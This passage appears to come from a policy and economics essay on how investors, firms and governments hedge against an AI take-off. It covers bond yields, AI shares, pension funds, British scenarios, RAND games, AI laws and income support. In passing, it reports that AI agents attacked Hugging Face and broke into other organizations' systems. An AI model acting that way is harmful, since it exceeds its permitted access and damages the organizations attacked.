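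A more plausible explanation is that many people fear AI will take their income while someone else gets rich. Suppose a worker sees a 10% chance that AI will halve their income within ten years, and γ is 2. If their income did halve, an extra dollar would be worth four times as much to them. On average, a safe dollar in ten years is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much as it would be without the risk, so the worker would accept a ten-year yield 2.6 percentage points lower.

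That worker is hedging, which pushes yields down. So the interest-rate test can't distinguish an economy in which nobody expects transformative AI from one in which some people expect to gain and others are saving in case they lose. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that models this effect. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. PIMCO, a large bond investor, also thinks AI may lower rates for some years through precautionary saving, even if it raises growth in the long run.

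Another explanation for falling yields is that AI makes government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue far more than public spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt and could lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. If so, falling yields would be a sign of optimism. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against an American default, which should have become cheaper if investors were less worried about the government's finances.

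The bond market therefore offers some evidence that investors take large effects from AI seriously, but it can't show how many of them have bought protection.

### AI shares as protection

Someone who fears losing their job to AI could buy shares in the companies that would profit. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), most of which AI agents wrote from Chen's outline, models this idea. In the model, a "singularity" suddenly raises total consumption by half, but the owners of private AI companies gain more than the whole increase, so the typical household's consumption falls by a quarter. Dividends from listed AI companies more than triple. AI shares therefore pay out when households most need the money, so households bid up their price.

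In the model, if the chance of a singularity is 1% a year, AI shares cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. If other shares paid 4% a year in dividends, AI shares would pay about 2%, and an investor would give up about 2 percentage points a year for protection. AI shares are a true hedge here because they do worse than other shares in every year without a singularity.

The high prices of real AI shares are weak evidence of hedging, because investors who only expect AI profits to grow quickly would also pay them. AI share prices also can't easily replace bond yields as a test of what investors expect. Chow and colleagues note that higher growth might raise profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make future profits worth less today, and the risk of extinction lowers the value of every share.

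AI shares are also unreliable protection for a worker. A worker who earns $60,000 a year and has saved $100,000 might want to be able to replace ten years of wages after a take-off. If AI shares rise tenfold, the worker needs to put $60,000 of those savings into them.

*What $60,000 of AI shares might be worth. All the numbers are invented for illustration.*

| What happens | Value of the shares |
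|---|---:|
| Take-off, shares rise tenfold | $600,000 |
| The same, but the government taxes half the gain | $330,000 |
| Take-off, but two-thirds of the gain goes to unlisted companies | $240,000 |
| Stall, shares fall by 70% | $18,000 |

Unlisted companies are the central problem in Chen's model. Ordinary investors could buy Anthropic's shares directly only from November 2026, after private backers had made most of the gains to that point. The companies that profit most from a take-off may not exist yet. Taxes are a problem for the worker only if the government spends the revenue on something other than payments to the public. If it pays everyone a generous dividend, the worker hardly needs the shares. The shares are also useless after human extinction, and worth little if AI makes most goods almost free. They therefore protect the worker mainly if AI destroys jobs, companies keep the profits,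 and courts and stock markets still work.

A pension fund has similar problems on a larger scale. A take-off that raised interest rates would help the fund in one way, because it could set aside less today for each fixed pension it has promised. A payment of $100 due in 20 years costs $67 to fund at a real rate of 2% and $46 at 4%. But if the fund's members lost their jobs, they would stop contributing, and their employer might fail. A fund that bought more AI shares to hedge against this would lose heavily in a stall, which is probably more likely than a take-off.

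It could instead bet against long-term bonds, which would lose value if rates rose. The bet would pay off as soon as other investors started to expect a take-off, while money is still useful. But Andrews and Farboodi's evidence suggests it would have lost money around most of the big releases so far. When the yield of a 20-year bond drops by 0.1 points, its price rises by about 2%, and anyone betting against it loses money.

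Chen argues that people who can't hedge may rationally oppose AI development that would benefit society as a whole. Chen warns that the formal result is wrong as written and holds only if the model leaves out extinction risk. Without that risk, a government could reduce opposition by promising to share the gains, but people who fear extinction would have no reason to change their minds because of such a promise.

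### Protection against a stall

Investors who worry about a stall can hedge more easily, by holding fewer AI shares and more government bonds. Bonds usually rise in value when investors expect slower growth, as they did on the day of Yardeni's AI scare, but they didn't help much in the week that Brooks examined.

In November, some investors seemed to prepare for an economic slowdown. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), finds that ordinary government bonds outperformed inflation-linked ones by the widest monthly margin since December 2022. It takes this to mean that investors had become more worried about slow growth than about inflation, partly because AI shares were falling. Cheaper oil and stricter central banks also contributed. But the ordinary bonds still lost 0.43% that month, so an investor who had bought them to offset losses on AI shares would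 have lost money on both.

### What other firms have changed

Surveys of ordinary firms mostly measure how many use AI and what they expect from it. Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

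Taken as expected values, these forecasts imply that a take-off is very unlikely. If a take-off would raise a firm's productivity by 50% within three years, and AI would not lower productivity otherwise, an average forecast of 1.4% implies a chance of at most 2.8%. But many executives probably gave the outcome they thought most likely and ignored the unlikely ones, so their firms could still have plans for a take-off.

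A small average can hide larger cuts at some firms. *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consulting company McKinsey, found that 32% of respondents expected their organization's workforce to shrink by at least 3% in the following year because of AI. Another 43% expected little change, and 13% expected growth.

Firms that adopt AI or cut staff are betting on the likely trajectory rather than hedging, and so are investors who put money into data centers. Sarma and colleagues treat such investment as a useful sign of what well-informed people believe, because investors have their own money at stake.

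A bank might hedge against a take-off by lending less to borrowers whose income depends on office work, and an insurer might keep extra capital in case many customers lose their jobs at once. Researchers could survey firms on how much they have spent on such measures and whether they would have spent it anyway. The headline figures on adoption and hiring don't show either.

### Why there might be so little hedging

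If investors and firms have bought little protection, the simplest explanation is that they don't believe in a take-off. The small effects that the executives forecast support this explanation. But some may believe in a take-off and have nothing suitable to buy. Insurers are withdrawing cover for AI, and a seller of protection against take-off might be bankrupt by the time it had to pay. The Geneva Association's survey suggests that there is demand for cover, at least for ordinary failures.

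Some firms may not hedge because they expect the government to rescue them. A bank that expects public support in a crisis has little reason to pay for its own protection, and if thousands of firms fail together, a government will find it hard to refuse help. A company's managers may also leave hedging to its shareholders, who can spread their money over many firms.

Prices and adoption figures can't separate these explanations, because all of them lead to the same inaction. To separate them, researchers could ask firms how likely they think a take-off is, then offer them cover at several prices from a seller that could plausibly still pay after one. If firms that put the chance at 5% bought the cover, its absence from the market would explain their inaction. If they refused it even at a low price, researchers could repeat the offer after telling them that no public rescue would come.

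## Whether governments hedge

Firms and households that have bought no protection against a take-off may be counting on the government to rescue them. A rescue will work only if the government has prepared, and its record with other unlikely disasters is not encouraging.

### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for preventing disasters or only for helping afterwards. The study compared federal spending, disaster damage and votes in about 3,100 counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. To isolate the effect of spending, it looked at changes within each county and controlled for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

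When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. On average, $27,000 of relief gained the party one extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and contingency planning, didn't measurably increase its vote. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, and not when it went to local governments for clearing debris.

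From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, yet preparedness was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. Statistical error alone means the $7 could be anything from about $1.60 to $13, though even $1.60 more than covers the cost. The estimate is also an average for projects the government had already chosen, so the next project would probably be worth less.

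The study can't show that voters would ignore preparation for AI, because most of that preparation is national and a comparison between counties can't detect votes that a president gains everywhere. The finding about individual payments is more worrying. A government may win votes by paying people who have lost their jobs to AI, but it is unlikely to win any by building the payment system a few years earlier. Korinek's small basic income has a political advantage because people would notice the money.

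### Pandemics before and after 2020

Severe pandemics resemble an AI catastrophe more than floods do, because they are rare and hit the whole country. The United States had plenty of warning before Covid-19. In 2005, as bird flu spread, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress provided about $6.1 billion within a year. Interest then faded. Officials handed out about 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. Federal preparedness grants to state and local health departments fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation.

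In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a new flu from China killing 586,000 Americans. Agencies disagreed about who was in charge and lacked money and supplies. That September, three months before Covid-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

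Britain had long ranked pandemic flu among its gravest risks and had held a pandemic exercise in 2016. But the public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It had planned for flu, and for coping with the disease rather than stopping its spread. A government that prepares for only one AI scenario could make the same mistake.

The American government took large financial risks on vaccines once Covid-19 was killing people. A drug company normally waits for trial results before producing a vaccine in bulk, because most candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, paid companies to run trials and prepare for mass production at the same time. It backed six vaccines that used three technologies. Moderna got about $950 million for development and $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own trials, but the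 government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized them. By late 2020 the program had committed roughly $18 billion.

Suppose each vaccine candidate had a 30% chance of success. Backing six independent candidates instead of one would then have raised a government's chance of getting a vaccine from 30% to 88% (1 − 0.7⁶). The real candidates weren't fully independent, because all six targeted the same protein on the virus. American regulators authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines that December and two others later, but never authorized the remaining two.

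The failures cost little compared with the losses that earlier vaccines could prevent. If Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion over about 18 months, it cost nearly $900 billion a month. Even if vaccines could prevent only a tenth of that, having them six days sooner was worth $18 billion.

However, Warp Speed hedged against a vaccine failing, not against a pandemic. By the time it began, more than 80,000 Americans had died and Congress had approved emergency money. It also benefited from older and much cheaper preparation. In 2006 Congress created an agency that could pay for unproven medicines, and in 2013 the Defense Department's research agency awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop its technology.

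Afterwards, interest faded again. The White House proposed a $65 billion preparedness program in 2021 and asked for $88 billion in 2022, but Congress funded neither. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the kind that Pfizer and Moderna made. If pandemic preparedness couldn't get lasting funding after a disease killed more than a million Americans, money to prepare for an AI disaster that hasn't happened will be even harder to win.

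### How Britain made its scenarios

The British government has at least turned its warnings about AI into scenarios that departments can use. The Government Office for Science made its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five factors that were both important and uncertain: what AI can do, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries get along. Two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

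For the 2026 set, the Office kept its method but added job losses as a separate factor, so that a scenario could combine heavy use of AI with few layoffs. It also rewrote every scenario using newer evidence.

The experts picked scenarios for their variety, and the Office deliberately gives no likelihoods. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, as it did in the earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, so that departments can test their own policies against the same background. These choices suit a testing tool, but they leave the hardest decisions to its users. A minister who learns that a benefits policy works in every scenario except take-off still has to judge whether take-off is likely enough to justify paying for a different one.

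According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the Office wants departments to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure, and to test their plans in each scenario. Departments can also choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. This is good advice, but it does not include triggers for action, so a department could follow all of it without deciding what to do when the measurements change.

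The Office reports that departments across government have used the scenarios to test policies. Specific decisions that the scenarios changed are much harder to find. Ministers announced new funding to address AI risks and a contingency plan for job losses within a few months of the June publication, but the timing doesn't show that the scenarios prompted either.

There is better evidence that they didn't reach the top of government. Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer, soon after the Office published its take-off scenario. About four months later, he told a committee of MPs, "I had to be persuaded to appoint an AI Minister in the Cabinet", though he was by then "extremely relieved" to have done so (quoted in Freedman (2026), *What’s Plan B?*). Liz Kendall, formerly the cabinet minister responsible for AI, writes in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that AI has not been a top priority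 for the government so far. Kendall is campaigning for more action, but the complaint is more credible because it seems to include her own time in office.

### What players lacked in RAND's games

RAND has studied what officials might need in a crisis through its Infinite Potential games, in which players have two hours to respond to a fictional emergency involving AGI. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 sessions totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. The games are meant to improve preparation, not to predict events.

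*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reports on 26 games about economic disruption that people from government, business and civil society played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The paper concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

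Many groups in RAND's games found the same gap in their tools over more than a year, which is informative, especially since some of the players came from government. But the result is also unsurprising, because RAND's designers made the crisis severe, and the games can't show how likely such a crisis is.

Players in another game dealt with AI that helps people create dangerous viruses. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists what that game suggested the government needs, including better biological surveillance, early warning systems and more intelligence work. Governments already know how to buy these things, but nobody has yet run a safety net for a country in which most office workers lose their jobs within a few years.

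### Public money for AI risk

Britain has started to pay for some of this. The first four amounts in the table come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the last comes from a minister's written answer, UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026).

*New British public money for AI risks, autumn 2026.*

| Program | £ million |
|---|---:|
| Detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures | 165 |
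| AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models | 120 |
| Center for finding security flaws in infrastructure and the economy | 70 |
| Cyber defense using AI agents | 60 |
| Institute for research on AI's economic effects | 23 |

The total is £438 million, or about £6 per person. Even if the government spent it all in one year, it would be about 0.015% of national output, compared with the 1% that is often optimal in Jones's model. The previous government program for flood defenses in England was worth £2.65 billion over two years. At $10 million per life, the AI package would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a disaster that kills 1% of the British population by about 1 in 12,000. The package is therefore easy to justify, and a larger one might be too if officials could find enough useful things to buy.

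Much of this money funds policies that are useful across scenarios, so it isn't strictly a hedge. Better cyber defenses are worth having even on the slow trajectory, because criminals already use AI, and biological surveillance also helps against natural diseases. The government might have paid for many of these policies without believing in a take-off. The AI Security Institute is closer to a hedge, because testing for loss of control is most valuable if AI becomes far more capable.

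The biological program includes £100 million for a new laboratory, which will also get up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits make the public money go further, but the laboratory will depend on companies whose products may create some of the threats it studies.

The American testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with much less. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. That year the government spent about $980 million on its stockpile of medical supplies, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a budget of more than $900 million, mostly from industry fees. Shulman and Thornley propose a prevention package that includes up to $1 billion a year for AI.

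The institutes also have far less power than a nuclear regulator. The Commission can order a reactor to shut down. Britain and the United States set up their AI institutes to test models that developers shared voluntarily, without the power to demand a model or stop its release. A developer has good reason to cooperate, since the institutes can find flaws it has missed, but it has the least reason when it expects the tests to reveal serious problems.

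Even without such powers, a testing institute can influence a government that listens. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Burnham received a letter from the AI Security Institute at the end of November and committed to pushing for major global safeguards before the G20 summit in Manchester a year later. No safeguard has followed yet, and AI could change a great deal before the summit.

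### Laws as hedges

Several governments have gone beyond voluntary testing. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

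California's and New York's laws mainly require developers to disclose information. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Neither law gives the state a general power to stop a dangerous model.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, test it, require changes and, if necessary, restrict or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

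An invented example shows how much the power to act can matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model will cause 100 units of damage, and a 60% chance that the required reports would reveal the danger in time. If a regulator can then stop the model, the reports prevent an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of damage. If the legislature must first pass a new law, with only a 10% chance of passing it in time, the reports prevent an average of 0.3 units. The same information is worth ten times as much to a government that can use it immediately. False alarms would reduce both figures, and by more for the regulator that can act on them.

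The European law exempts research and testing on models that a developer hasn't yet put on the market, so the Commission may have little power over a take-off that begins inside a laboratory. California could learn about such a model from a developer's internal assessments but couldn't do much about it. A better hedge would combine California's ability to learn about unreleased models with the Commission's powers. It would also need a legal basis that lasts, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

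All these laws deal with dangerous models. None of them pays anyone who loses a job to a safe and useful one.

### Income support

Britain has begun to plan for job losses from AI. *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses* (Koopman 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in September that a plan for severe disruption to the job market was one of his top priorities. The plan might include changes to labor policy and regulation. Narayan also said that there was no evidence yet of an overall fall in employment due to AI, though official figures might understate the effect because companies don't always explain why they hire fewer people. The government was right to start planning before job losses showed up in the statistics.

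Ministers mostly describe research and training. When an MP asked in November how the government was monitoring AI's effects on jobs, the answer covered the new research institute, a taskforce, and training in AI skills for ten million workers by 2030. It didn't mention new income support, although the MP hadn't asked about it. Training people to use AI is mainly a bet that AI will help workers, as in the economic boom in one of the Office's two steady scenarios. If AI can do the whole job, the training may be worth little.

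Freedman notes that a recent official report on youth unemployment by the former minister Alan Milburn assumes there will be plenty of jobs and has no alternative plan in case AI removes them. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, published in December, implies that the government is not yet ready.

In the United States, a wave of job losses would reduce federal revenue just as spending on support had to rise. Wenger (2026) calculates in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* that taxes on labor supply two-thirds of federal revenue. If revenue from those taxes fell by a tenth, the government would lose about $350 billion a year. Taxes on AI companies' profits could make up some of this loss, but only if the companies pay them in the United States and Congress sets the rates high enough.

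Several researchers have proposed ways to protect incomes. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Robert Litan proposes insuring American workers against disruption from AI and estimates the cost. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* uses AI agents to compare 24 labor, welfare and tax policies at different levels of disruption. It recommends a "least regret" plan centered on a negative income tax.

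Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose income falls below a certain level. Suppose it guarantees $15,000 a year and reduces the payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone with no earnings receives $15,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives a $10,000 payment, and payments stop at earnings of $30,000. If ten million people who earned more than $30,000 lost all their income, payments would rise by $150 billion a year without any new law. Officials also wouldn't have to prove that AI had caused each job loss.

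Like Korinek's basic income, Google DeepMind's recommendation would be a real hedge, with the advantage that it would expand automatically in a take-off. But the government would still have to fund it, and the tax base might shrink at the same time.

### Analysis, capacity, authority and money

Governments have done much more to understand these dangers than to pay for protection.

*What governments have prepared for AI, and what is still missing.*

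| Kind of preparation | What exists | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | British scenarios, research on jobs, games that include officials | Few documented decisions that followed from it |
| Capacity | Testing institutes, cyber and biological defenses | A proven way to support millions of displaced workers |
| Standing authority | European power to restrict or recall models, American state reporting laws | Power over dangerous models before release |
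| Money committed | Hundreds of millions of pounds in Britain, mostly for security | Funds set aside for a severe loss of wages |

The table includes spending that governments could justify without a take-off, so it makes them look better hedged than a strict test would. By the strict test, the European Commission's powers over AI models are probably the strongest hedge. They impose costs on developers every year and would matter most if a model turned out to be dangerous. But the powers will achieve little if officials never dare to use them, and the Commission has had them for only a few months.

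### Was it reasonable to wait?

A government can defend its restraint on the grounds that nobody knew in 2023 which rules advanced AI would require. A law written around that year's chatbots might not have covered the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. Britain's pandemic plans show that a government can spend years preparing for the wrong thing. Scenarios and testing let governments learn more first at little expense. Money for AI risks would also have come out of other public spending, and patients waiting for operations could reasonably object to a large reserve against a disaster that most experts considered unlikely.

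Governments can also improvise. On March 20, 2020, Britain announced a furlough scheme that would pay most of the wages of workers who couldn't work during the pandemic, and it opened the scheme a month later. The scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs at a cost of about £70 billion. A minister could conclude that if officials can build a payment system in a month, they don't need to build one for AI now.

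The United States did worse. Congress wanted to replace lost wages in 2020, but many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a separate amount for each worker, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefit. Many people received more than they had earned at work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraud in the pandemic unemployment programs cost $100 billion to $135 billion. A small part of that sum would have paid for much better systems before the pandemic.

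Furlough also solved an easier problem, because the workers had jobs to return to. The scheme could keep them on their employers' payrolls and then close. Workers whom AI has replaced may have no such jobs, and a government can't borrow forever to pay them. It might also need to make the payments during a cyberattack. Barker reports that Burnham warned MPs about AI after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits, and that Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks. A second account is a small hedge, but households have to arrange it themselves.

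*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of job losses does not justify failing to help workers now. This argument is persuasive for policies that take years to set up and would do some good even if few jobs were lost, such as modern benefit systems. It is less persuasive for a large permanent program, which could waste a lot of money if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys.

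Restraint was therefore more reasonable for some policies than for others. Few governments knew enough in 2023 to write good limits on AI models, but all of them could have hired more testers and repaired their benefit systems without knowing when a take-off might come. By late 2026, agents had broken into other organizations' systems and two leading developers had paused training, which also made it harder to argue that governments needed to learn more before giving a regulator emergency powers.

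### How to recognize a hedge

A budget line would be better evidence of a hedge than a new strategy or taskforce, provided that ministers admitted they wouldn't need it on the slow or steady trajectory and published its break-even probability alongside it.

Evidence that a government has hedged against job losses might be an automatic trigger for payments, with the money and the computer system already in place. For dangerous models, the evidence might be a regulator that can halt a training run for 30 days while the legislature decides what to do next. The short limit would make this power less dangerous to grant, though a developer could still lose a lot from a mistaken order.

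Britain's National Audit Office could help to find out whether the scenarios affect policy by asking each department which policy it had tested, in which scenario the policy failed, and what the department then changed. If several departments could show that they had moved money or rewritten rules in response, the scenarios would deserve more credit than the public record now supports. Workshop notes alone would mean that the government had learned about the risk without hedging against it.

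Preparations also need to last through a few years without a crisis. The American mask stockpile looked adequate until officials used it once and failed to refill it. A government could protect its AI testers from the same neglect by funding them through a fee on developers, much as the United States funds its nuclear regulator. Their budget then wouldn't depend on how recently something had gone wrong. The government could also hold unannounced drills in which officials have to pay a million test claims or get a developer to shut down a model within hours.
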